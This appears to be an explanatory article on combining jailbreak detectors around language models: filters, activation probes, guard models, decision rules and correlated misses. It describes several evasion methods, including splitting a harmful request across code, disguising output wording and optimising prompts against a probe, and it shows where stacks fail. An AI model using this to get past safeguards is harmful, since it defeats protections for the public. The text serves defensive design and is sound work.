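# Stacking detectors around a language model: when several layers raise an attacker's cost and when one layer decides

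## How detectors are combined around a language model

Some users ask large language models for dangerous things, such as working malware or instructions for making a chemical weapon. Companies that offer these models therefore surround them with detectors, which inspect an input, an output or the model's internal state and either flag it or let it pass. Detectors are one kind of guardrail, a safeguard that developers place around a model to stop harmful use. Several guardrails around one model form a stack, and each guardrail is a layer. Attackers usually try to use a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising a request so that the model gives an answer it would otherwise refuse.

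Developers now routinely stack safeguards around language models. OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model with classifiers that run alongside it and offline detection of abuse, and with GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, note that developers rarely explain the reason for stacking, which is that one detector may catch what another misses. How well this works depends partly on what each detector can read and partly on the rule that combines their verdicts into one decision.

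### What each layer can read

The first detector is usually an input filter, which checks the prompt before the model receives it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, describes early filters that measured perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model. Those filters worked only against attacks that append a string of gibberish to the prompt. Later ones judge the meaning of the text. An input filter saves computation because a prompt it blocks never reaches the model, but it must judge the request from the prompt alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past an input filter at Anthropic by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a harmless-looking program and telling the model to reassemble it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that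 filters handle common encodings such as Base64 and take the conversation history into account, since harmful intent may be spread over several turns.

The next layer is the model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests. These refusals apply by default to every user. They raise no separate flag, so they are a layer but not strictly a detector. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's maker sets this behaviour, so a company that only runs the model has to train it further to add a restriction of its own. The company can also write standing instructions into the model's context, but the attacker's text is in the same context.

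While the model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In the simplest version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also claims that attackers find internal activity much harder to manipulate than the final text. That may hold for many attacks, but not all. Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised prompts against a probe on a small open model. The probe separated ordinary harmful prompts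 from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the optimised ones.

A guard model is a second language model, fine-tuned to judge text against a policy. An operator can run it on prompts, responses or both, so many input and output filters are guard models. Zhang and colleagues list its independence from the model it protects and the ease of updating it as advantages. But it needs a separate pass over the text and has no access to what happens inside the protected model, a limitation that *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) stresses. That paper also argues that by the time a filter checks the response, the attack has already succeeded. This seems too strong for a chatbot whose operator withholds the response until the check is complete, since the user has received nothing yet.

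The output filter checks what the model produced, however the request was worded, before the user sees it. Attackers respond by having the model disguise its text, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which examines the response together with the prompt. They then hired red-teamers, people who try to break a system to test it. The red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate input and output filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier alone. The single detector that saw the whole exchange therefore had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as the two that each saw half of it. The counts are small, and the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output filter, but the result is a reason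 not to judge a stack by its number of layers.

### Misses, false alarms and attacker cost

A miss is a harmful item that a detector lets pass, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items it misses. A false alarm is a harmless item that the detector flags. It becomes a false refusal if the user loses an answer as a result. Not every false alarm does, because some stacks respond to a flag with a second check.

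The usual measure for a whole stack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker obtains a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model produces harmful content. An input filter's miss rate is different because it counts every harmful prompt the filter lets through, including those the model then refuses.

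Zhang and colleagues added a probe-based check to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 39.4% to 3.3%. False refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. None of the attacks adapted to the probe.

A real attacker can try again, and an adaptive attacker changes the input in response to the defence. We therefore need a third quantity, attacker cost, which is the number of tries and the time, money, skill or lost accounts that a success takes. Cunningham and colleagues measure it partly in the hours that red-teamers report spending. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity covers two aspects of attacker cost: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.

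### Physical order and decision rule

A diagram of a stack shows the order in which the detectors receive an item. It usually leaves out the decision rule, which combines their verdicts into a decision to block or release the item. People use "series" and "parallel" to describe both the order and the rule, which causes a lot of confusion.

Under the any-flag rule, the stack blocks if at least one detector flags, so an attacker must get past all of them. Engineers call this 1-out-of-N, because one working detector out of N is enough. Littlewood and Strigini use it as the simplest model for running several intrusion detectors on a computer network in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004). They note that adding a detector under this rule can only raise the share of attacks caught, but it also brings more false alarms and higher running costs.

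Under the all-flag rule, or N-out-of-N, the stack blocks only if every detector flags. An attacker needs to pass just one.

Voting is a middle option between blocking when any detector flags and blocking only when all of them do. A k-out-of-N rule blocks when at least k of the N detectors flag, so under a 2-out-of-3 rule the attacker has to get past two detectors. Littlewood and Strigini describe voting as comparatively rare in security. Some systems combine the detectors' scores and then apply a threshold, instead of collecting a yes-or-no verdict from each detector.

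An escalation cascade saves money by running a cheap detector, A, on every item and sending only the items it flags to a more expensive detector, B, which decides. If A passes an item, B never sees it. A row of filters looks the same in a diagram, but it sends B the items that A passes, and a flag from A is final. The table shows what each arrangement does with one item.

| Verdict of A | Verdict of B | Any-flag rule | All-flag rule | Escalation cascade, A then B |
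|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | release | release | release (B never runs) |
| pass | flag | block | release | release (B never runs) |
| flag | pass | block | release | release (B overrules A) |
| flag | flag | block | block | block |

The cascade and the all-flag rule give the same result in every row. An attacker therefore has two ways through a cascade. An input passes if A doesn't flag it, even if B would have, or if A flags it but B doesn't. Designers can make A, the detector that takes less compute, harder to evade by setting it to flag inputs more readily, since a flag from A doesn't affect the user unless B also flags the input. Cunningham and colleagues did this in a cascade they built at Anthropic.

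The table applies only when each verdict arrives and is matched to the right item, which may not happen on a busy server. The server processes many users' requests in one batch. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary batching, without safeguards to keep each probe reading with its own request, released 878 HarmBench responses that the same policy otherwise refused. If the software treats a missing verdict as a pass, the stack has one fewer working layer than designed.

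### Why filters in a row count as parallel

Reliability engineers use a reliability block diagram to draw a system as blocks between a start point and an end point. The system works if a path of working blocks connects the two points, so blocks in series must all work, but only one of the blocks in parallel has to. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, warns that the lines do not represent signals passing between components and that the order of the blocks does not matter.

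Safety valves are the standard example of a system whose reliability diagram differs from its physical layout. In *Reliability Block Diagram (RBD)*, Castanier gives students two valves, one behind the other in a pipe, that stay open in normal operation and close in an emergency. The valves are physically in series, but either one can stop the flow, so the shutdown fails only if both fail to close. The correct diagram therefore shows them in parallel.

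Two filters under the any-flag rule count as parallel, even though a prompt passes through them one after the other, because either filter can stop a harmful prompt. The detectors in an escalation cascade also run one after the other, but they count as series because both have to work for the stack to stop a harmful item.

The diagram also changes with the kind of error, so calling a stack "series" or "parallel" makes no sense without naming the error. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand draw the same two valves in parallel for failure to close on command and in series for needless closure, because one valve that shuts without cause is enough to stop the pipeline. In general, a k-out-of-n system for performing the safety function is an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n system for avoiding false trips. With two detectors under the any-flag rule, one has to work to catch a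 harmful prompt, and both have to leave a harmless one unflagged for it to get through.

Medical researchers use "parallel" and "serial" to describe the rule for combining test results. In *Evaluation of Antibody Tests for Mycobacterium bovis Infection in Pigs and Deer*, an animal counts as positive in a parallel reading if either of two tests is positive, and in a serial reading only if both are. *Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions* calculates how pairs of rapid tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, would have performed on pregnant women in Colombia. Parallel pairs would have detected 92.4% to 98.7% of infections and correctly cleared 97.5% to 99.6% of uninfected women. Serial pairs would have detected fewer infections, 86.1% to 96.2%, but cleared at least 99.7% of uninfected women.

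### Two detectors, worked through

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful items and falsely flag 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses. In practice, detectors' errors are often not independent.

Under the any-flag rule, a harmful item gets through only if both detectors miss it, which happens with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%. A harmless item avoids a false alarm only if neither detector flags it, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396, or 3.96%.

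Under the all-flag rule, the stack flags an item only if both detectors flag it. It therefore misses 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.19, or 19%, of harmful items and raises false alarms on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%, of harmless ones. A third detector with the same error rates allows a 2-out-of-3 vote. The table applies all these rules to 1,000 harmful items and 10,000 harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful items missed, of 1,000 | Harmless items flagged, of 10,000 |
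|---|---|---|
| One detector | 100 | 200 |
| Two detectors, any-flag rule | 10 | 396 |
| Two detectors, all-flag rule or escalation cascade | 190 | 4 |
| Three detectors, 2-out-of-3 vote | 28 | 12 |

With the same two detectors, the choice of rule changes the number of misses by a factor of 19. The all-flag stack misses nearly twice as many harmful items as either detector alone. That is close to the sum of their separate misses. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025), from the Dutch engineering society KIVI, uses the same approximation for valves on parallel pipes, adding their failure probabilities. In exchange, the operator gets 4 false alarms instead of 200. The cascade version also runs the more expensive detector on only 200 of the 10,000 harmless items.

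Public health programmes make the same trade-off. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on neglected tropical diseases, describes two-step testing in which only people who test positive on the first test take the second. The share of infections the pair detects is the product of the shares each test detects. If the first test detects 95% of infections and the second 80%, the pair detects 76%, less than either test alone.

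Real stacks often mix the rules. *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)*, a text from the Norwegian university NTNU, gives an example in which a component of reliability 0.99 is in series with a parallel pair of reliability 0.9 each, for a total reliability of 0.9801. The equivalent detector stack has a first stage that uses little compute, catches 99% of harmful items and escalates them to two detectors, either of which can block them. The stack misses 1.99% of harmful items. The first stage misses 1%, and improving the later detectors would not recover those items.

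All of these calculations assume that the detectors judge the same item. Alotaibi and Ahmed caution that the layers of a deployed stack run one after another, so a layer that alters or adds to the prompt changes what the next layer receives.

### Two rival claims

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the dispute over redundancy with an attacker who faces several servers doing the same job. If the attacker has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each of N servers, the work grows N-fold. If the attacker finds a defect that opens a back door in all of them, the extra servers add hardly any work. And if compromising one server can subvert the whole set, the servers are in effect a series system.

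Some people argue that each added detector multiplies the attacker's difficulty. If one detector misses one attack in ten, a second leaves one in a hundred and a third leaves one in a thousand, so the number of tries an attacker needs rises tenfold with each layer. Others argue that only the weakest layer matters, because the attacker looks for the detector that is easiest to pass, and that the remaining layers add expense and false refusals but no protection.

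## The probability that every layer misses the same input

A designer needs to know a stack's joint miss rate, the share of harmful items that every detector in it misses. People who expect each new detector to make an attack ten times harder are multiplying the detectors' separate miss rates, which is correct only if the misses are independent. Two stacks whose detectors have the same separate miss rates can have very different joint miss rates.

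### Miss correlation

Take a set of harmful items and run two detectors on all of them. Give each detector a 1 for every item it misses and a 0 for every item it flags. The miss correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns of ones and zeros. It is 0 if the misses are uncorrelated and 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same items. If p1 and p2 are the two miss rates, the definition of correlation gives

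P(both miss) = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

If two detectors with miss rates p1 and p2 err independently, the probability that both miss the same input is p1·p2. In general, the probability is p1·p2 plus the covariance of their misses, which measures how much more often they miss together than they would by chance. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) derives this formula for two programs that a safety system runs side by side.

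Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful items, and the correlation φ between their misses is 0.4. The joint miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%, whereas multiplying the miss rates gives 1%. The second detector catches 54% of the harmful items that get past the first, which may well be worth having, but an operator who multiplied the miss rates would expect it to catch 90%.

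The error from multiplying miss rates grows as detectors improve. If two detectors each miss one harmful item in 1,000 and the correlation between their misses (φ) is only 0.1, about one harmful item in 10,000 gets past both. Multiplication gives one in a million, which is about a hundred times too low. The Centre for Software Reliability, in *Diversity*, warns against the same calculation for pairs of programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

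Under the all-flag rule, correlation between the detectors' misses lowers the stack's miss rate instead of raising it. The stack misses an item if either detector does, so its miss rate is p1 + p2 − P(both miss), and P(both miss) grows as the misses coincide more. The table gives the results for two detectors that each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful items.

| Miss correlation φ | Missed under the any-flag rule | Missed under the all-flag rule |
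|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 | 200 |
| 0 | 10 | 190 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 172 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 154 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 118 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

With these miss rates φ cannot go below −0.11, because at that point the detectors have no misses in common.

### Limits that hold at any correlation

Some limits apply even if nobody has measured φ. Under the any-flag rule, an item that gets through must be among those that the strongest detector misses. The joint miss rate therefore never exceeds the strongest detector's miss rate:

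P(all miss) ≤ min(p1, p2, …, pN)

Under the all-flag rule, everything the weakest detector misses gets through, along with anything else that the others miss:

P(at least one misses) ≥ max(p1, p2, …, pN)

The argument that only the weakest layer matters therefore applies only to the all-flag rule, and even there it is slightly too optimistic. Under that rule, the stack performs as well as its weakest layer if the other layers miss nothing that the weakest one catches, and worse otherwise. Under the any-flag rule the argument is wrong, because the stack performs as well as its strongest layer even when the layers' misses overlap as much as they can.

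These limits also affect how to read a reported φ. Two detectors can miss exactly the same items only if their miss rates are equal. If one misses 5% of harmful items and the other 20%, the joint miss rate cannot exceed 5%, and φ cannot exceed about 0.46. At that value, the weaker detector adds nothing because it catches no items that the stronger one misses, but a reader who takes 0.46 for a moderate correlation would conclude that it helps.

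### Why separately built detectors miss the same things

Two detectors may tend to miss the same inputs even if their developers never spoke to each other. Software engineers once had separate teams write the same program and ran the versions together, hoping that one could make up for another's bugs. In experiments, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

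In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) offered an explanation based on all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Later authors call the proportion of these programs that fail on input x the difficulty of x, or θ(x). For detectors, θ(x) is the chance that a detector developed in a certain way misses input x.

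Eckhardt and Lee assume that the teams are perfectly separate, so that each version is a random draw from this population and no draw affects another. On a given input x, two versions both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability that both fail on it is the average of θ² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. The variance is zero only if all the inputs that occur are equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and separately built versions fail together more often, on average, than the product of their failure rates.

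Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other, so it lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

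A failure is evidence that the input is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, give the example of two versions of flight-control software. Programmers find it harder to write correct responses for a landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in perfect weather. If one version has just failed, the conditions are probably difficult, so the other version is more likely than usual to fail too.

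The effect can be large. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and each detector misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each detector misses 91% of those. Within each group the misses are independent. Each detector misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10, or 10% of all attacks. The joint miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.0829

or 8.3%. The second detector has removed less than a fifth of the misses. An attack that gets past the first detector is a hard one with probability 0.91, and the second detector rarely catches those.

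In this example φ is 0.81, although the detectors share no code, developers or training data. A high φ between two guardrails therefore does not show that shared training data caused it, because differences in difficulty can produce the same figure.

Adding detectors of the same kind reduces misses slowly. Under the any-flag rule, three detectors miss 7.5% of attacks and ten still miss 3.9%. Majority voting misses more. The 2-out-of-3 vote, which missed 2.8% of harmful items under independence, misses 9.8% here, and a 3-out-of-5 vote misses 9.9%. Most detectors miss the hard attacks, so enlarging the panel makes the majority more likely to miss them.

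Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for software versions that vote. In one of their hypothetical cases, the system is most reliable with seven versions and becomes less reliable as more are added. In another, each version fails on average twice in 10,000 runs, and the designer wants a system that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed when some inputs are harder than others.

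A second layer can still reduce failures. In a small invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails on 0.58% of demands, and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%. Multiplying the individual failure rates would have given about 0.003%. All the failures occur in 1% of the demands, so difficulty varies a great deal compared with the average failure rate.

The model also describes an average over all the pairs that developers might build. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs. An operator can't know whether they do without testing the actual pair, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between versions rather than assume a value for it.

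### The beta factor

Engineers who study hardware often use a simpler model of joint failure. They attribute a share β of each component's failures to common causes and treat the remaining failures as independent. PTC, in *Beta Factor Model*, a page of documentation for reliability software, states the central assumption, which is that a common cause makes every component in the group fail at once. For N detectors with the same low miss rate p, the joint miss rate is roughly

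P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^N

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.4, two detectors jointly miss about 4.4%. PTC leaves out independent failures that happen to coincide, which reduces the formula to βp, or 4%. Because βp does not depend on N, adding layers cannot bring the joint miss rate below 4% in this example. For two detectors with low miss rates, β and φ are nearly equal.

This model suits a fault that disables a whole stack. If a shared preprocessing step cuts off long prompts, for instance, no detector receives the end of the text, and adding more detectors doesn't help. The model is less suited to attacks that vary in difficulty, because each new detector has some small chance of catching a hard one. In the example with easy and hard attacks, a β of 0.83 reproduces the pair's joint miss rate of 8.3%. But the model then predicts 8.3% for ten detectors as well, whereas the difficulty model predicts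 3.9%.

Measuring two detectors is not enough to predict what a third will add. Eckhardt and Lee similarly questioned whether earlier models of software failure could use a single correlation coefficient to describe how several versions of a program fail together, since the chance of a shared failure probably varies with the input.

### Detectors that find different things hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the versions to come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

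P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose that 10% of attacks are hard for detector A and a different 10% are hard for detector B. As before, each detector misses 91% of the attacks that are hard for it and 1% of the rest, so it misses 10% overall. The probability that both miss the same attack is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.91 × 0.01 = 0.0019, or 0.19%, about a fifth of what it would be for independent detectors. A designer can therefore do better than independence, which people often treat as the ideal.

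Mixing methods can help even if the covariance stays positive. The square (θA − θB)² is never negative, so on every input θA·θB is at most the average of θA² and θB². On average, a mixed pair therefore fails no more often than the mean of the failure rates of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, uses this result to advise designers of safety systems to build one channel with each method if the two are about equally good. Littlewood and colleagues report a related theorem for larger systems. With five versions and three equally good methods, using the methods 2, 2 and 1 times is better than using them 3, 1 and 1 times.

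These results assume that any one working version is enough, which corresponds to the any-flag rule. Littlewood and colleagues note that the results do not carry over to 2-out-of-3 systems, where one can construct cases in which diverse methods do worse than a single method.

The methods also have to be about equally good. If B is much less reliable than A, two versions built by A may beat a mixed pair, even though A and B fail on very different inputs. But the two best products in a ranking may not make the best pair, a point Littlewood and Strigini raise for operators who want to buy two intrusion detectors. Suppose the best detector misses 5% of attacks and the runner-up misses 6%, with a φ of 0.6 between them. Then 3.4% of attacks get past both. If a third detector misses 15% but has a φ of only 0.05 with the best one, 1.1% get past that pair.

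### From programs to intrusion detectors

Littlewood and Strigini apply the model to intrusion detectors by defining θA(x) as the probability that detector A misses attack x. QA is A's average miss rate over all attacks, and P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x. The joint miss rate is then

P(both miss) = Σ P(x)·θA(x)·θB(x) = QA·QB + cov(θA, θB)

They count circumstances such as network traffic as part of the attack, because a heavy load could make both detectors miss more. They also expect detectors to differ from software versions in two ways. Detectors will have higher miss rates, because a detection method has natural limits even when the program has no bugs. But designers have a better chance of guessing which pairs of detectors have low covariance, since they can look at the cues each detector uses.

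Nobody can know θ for every possible attack. An operator can, however, estimate miss rates for each type of attack, and Littlewood and Strigini rewrite the equation so that it uses those. Within each type, the joint miss rate is the product of the two detectors' miss rates plus whatever covariance remains inside the type. They also apply the strongest-layer limit type by type:

P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(type i)·min(QA|i, QB|i)

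where QA|i is the share of type i attacks that detector A misses.

Suppose half the attacks on a chatbot use role-play and half use encoded text. Detector A misses 2% of the role-play attacks and 30% of the encoded ones, while detector B misses 25% and 4%. Overall, A misses 16% of attacks and B misses 14.5%. From these overall rates, the operator can conclude only that the pair misses at most 14.5%. The rates by type show that the pair misses at most 2% of role-play attacks and 4% of encoded ones, which is at most 3% overall. The operator can calculate this limit without running both detectors on the same items.

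If misses were independent within each type of attack, this pair would miss 0.85% of attacks. That figure is probably too low. Littlewood and colleagues expect that a narrow class of demands will usually cause similar problems for both designers, so some correlation remains within each type. The true figure would then lie between 0.85% and 3%. Operators need miss rates by type of attack to use this method, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2004 that tests of intrusion detectors often reported only averages.

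### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to keep redundant components from failing together. One is separation, which means isolating the components from common causes of failure, for instance by keeping development teams apart so that they don't pass on their misunderstandings. Two guard models that rival companies train on their own data would be separated. Separation can at best make the components' failures independent, and designers should not expect it to achieve that, because both components still receive the same inputs.

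Designers who use forced diversity make the components differ on purpose, for example by requiring different algorithms or combining a probe with a guard model. They don't need to know in advance which inputs each component will tend to miss. They hope the difficulty functions will differ enough to reduce the covariance, and perhaps even make it negative.

Tailored diversity requires more knowledge, because the designer must find out what is most likely to get past the existing layers and make the next layer especially strong against it. For example, an operator who finds that a guard model misses encoded text might add a filter that decodes it. Littlewood and Strigini surveyed proposals for diversity in computer security and found that most did not tailor it. They thought there was room to do so, because attacks fall into general categories and defences differ in how well they handle each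 one.

All three approaches concern how people build components, and their effect on misses is uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini criticise a paper that declared a system safe from common failures because its parts used different programming languages and platforms. They argue that this described the designers' intentions without establishing how well the design worked. Strigini adds that engineers often have some idea of which mistakes a development method makes likely, but seldom know which inputs those mistakes will affect.

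Improving the components can also make them more alike. If two teams are writing versions of the same program and one reports an error in the specification, the project manager will presumably send the correction to both. Strigini notes that the correction may also pass on the first team's view of the problem, including its blind spots. Popov and Littlewood, in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, study a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Developers of guardrails could face the same trade-off when they add every new jailbreak to the training data of every detector. Each detector improves, and the stack probably does too, but by less than one would expect from the detectors' separate miss rates.

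### Does probability apply to deliberate attacks?

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to attacks even though attackers do not act at random, because the defender is uncertain about what will come and when. The attacker is uncertain too, because they don't fully know the system. Littlewood and Strigini compare this with software failures. Some engineers thought these were "systematic" and could not be described by probability, because a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time under the same conditions. But nobody could predict when such an input would next arrive.

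Another objection is that major attacks are one-off events, so there are no frequencies to count. Littlewood and Strigini accept that probability must then express strength of belief, and they do not expect precise forecasts from it. They value it mainly because it allows comparisons, such as whether one design is better than another over a wide range of assumptions, and because it makes experts set out their reasoning for others to check.

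They do accept that intent makes some difference. Once attackers discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the rate of new kinds of intrusion differs from the rate of all intrusions. They suggest the average time to the first successful intrusion as one simple measure of security.

The harder problem for the equations is that every average in this section depends on P(x), the mix of attacks, which attackers control, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge. In the example with easy and hard attacks, an attacker who sends only hard ones faces two detectors that each miss 91%. These attacks are all equally difficult, so the detectors' misses are independent and φ drops from 0.81 to 0, but the stack is almost useless because 83% of the attacks still get past both detectors.

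The strongest-layer limit still holds, since it is true for any mix of attacks. But it has to be calculated from the miss rates on the mix the attacker sends, and an operator who has tested the detectors only on a fixed benchmark doesn't know those rates.

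## False alarms, thresholds and the order of detectors

An operator can't know in advance which attacks will come, but can measure false alarms every day because nearly all traffic is harmless. For the same reason, most alarms are false even when the detector is good.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 100 harmful ones. The table uses the detectors from the earlier example. Each misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

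| Arrangement | Harmful requests flagged, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of 999,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 19,998 | 0.45% |
| Two detectors, any-flag rule | 99 | 39,596 | 0.25% |
| Two detectors, all-flag rule | 81 | 400 | 17% |
| Three detectors, 2-out-of-3 vote | 97 | 1,184 | 7.6% |

Under the any-flag rule, the second detector catches 9 more harmful requests and flags about 19,600 more harmless ones. The last column comes from Bayes' theorem:

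P(harmful | alarm) = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

Here b is the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. D is the detection rate, or 1 minus the miss rate, and F is the false-alarm rate. When b is tiny, F dominates the result, and overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to an imaginary computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that false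 alarms limit intrusion detectors more than misses do. Several of the systems he reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his target.

He worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to draw on, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

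This argument applies only partly to language models. If staff read flagged conversations, or the operator suspends accounts, the share of alarms that are real matters a great deal. If the stack only withholds an answer, nobody has to stay alert, and the operator should look at the share of harmless requests that the stack refuses. That share is 2% for one detector and about 4% for the any-flag pair, whatever the base rate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an option between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. A chatbot operator could similarly suspend an account only after several flags.

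The 17% in the table also depends on false alarms being independent. They probably aren't, because harmless requests differ in difficulty too. A nurse's question about fatal drug doses is likely to look suspicious to most detectors. If the correlation between the two detectors' false alarms is 0.4, the all-flag pair flags 0.82% of harmless requests instead of 0.04%, and only about 1% of its alarms are real. The any-flag pair's false-alarm rate falls slightly, from 3.96% to 3.18%.

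### The ROC curve

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between those points.

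A proper ROC curve never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. Axelsson explains that an operator can reach any point on that line by choosing at random, for each item, between the two points' threshold settings. Where the curve dips below the line, the detector does worse than this random mixture.

A 10% miss rate with a 2% false alarm rate is only one point on a detector's curve. Comparing one detector at 2% false alarms with a pair at 3.96% doesn't show whether the pair is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because part of the pair's advantage comes from flagging more requests of both kinds.

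### A fixed budget of false alarms

Suppose the operator will accept false refusals on 2% of harmless requests, however many detectors there are. To see what a second detector adds, we need a whole ROC curve. Assume that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 3.34 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.05 then gives the detector from before, with 2% false alarms and 10% misses.

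Under the any-flag rule, two such detectors must share the false-alarm budget. If their false alarms are independent, each may flag only about 1% of harmless requests, so both thresholds must rise to 2.32. Each detector then misses 15.6% of harmful requests. If their misses are also independent, the pair misses 0.156², or 2.4%. This is much better than 10% but worse than the 1% in the original example, which allowed nearly twice as many false alarms.

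The operator could also use the first detector alone and lower its threshold to 1.76. This raises its false alarms to 3.96% and cuts its misses from 10% to 5.7%, with no second detector to buy or run. The table compares the options, still assuming that false alarms are independent.

| Harmful requests missed by | 2% false alarms | 3.96% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10.0% | 5.7% |
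| Two detectors, φ = 0 | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Two detectors, φ = 0.4 | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| Two detectors, φ = 0.8 | 13.0% | 8.2% |

With a miss correlation (φ) of 0.8, two detectors perform worse than one on the same false-alarm budget. They break even at a φ of about 0.57 for the smaller budget and 0.52 for the larger one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that adding a detector can't reduce the share of attacks caught, but this holds only if the existing thresholds don't change. The table somewhat understates the performance of similar detectors, because detectors that miss the same harmful requests may also flag the same harmless ones, in which case each could keep a lower threshold.

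A fixed false-alarm budget also nearly removes the gap between the any-flag and all-flag rules. Under the all-flag rule, each detector may flag 14% of harmless requests, since 0.14 × 0.14 is about 0.02. The thresholds fall to 1.07, each detector misses only 1.2% of harmful requests, and the stack misses 2.4%, the same as under the any-flag rule. At equal thresholds, the all-flag stack missed 19 times as many harmful requests as the any-flag stack, nearly all because the two rules produced different numbers of false alarms.

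The two rules tie in this example, but other score distributions favour one or the other. In *Optimal Serial Distributed Decision Fusion* (1988), Viswanathan, Thomopoulos and Tumuluri compared rules for combining two or three radar sensors at fixed false-alarm rates. Among the rules that combine separate verdicts, the any-flag rule did best for a target whose echo fluctuates in strength.

### Combining scores instead of verdicts

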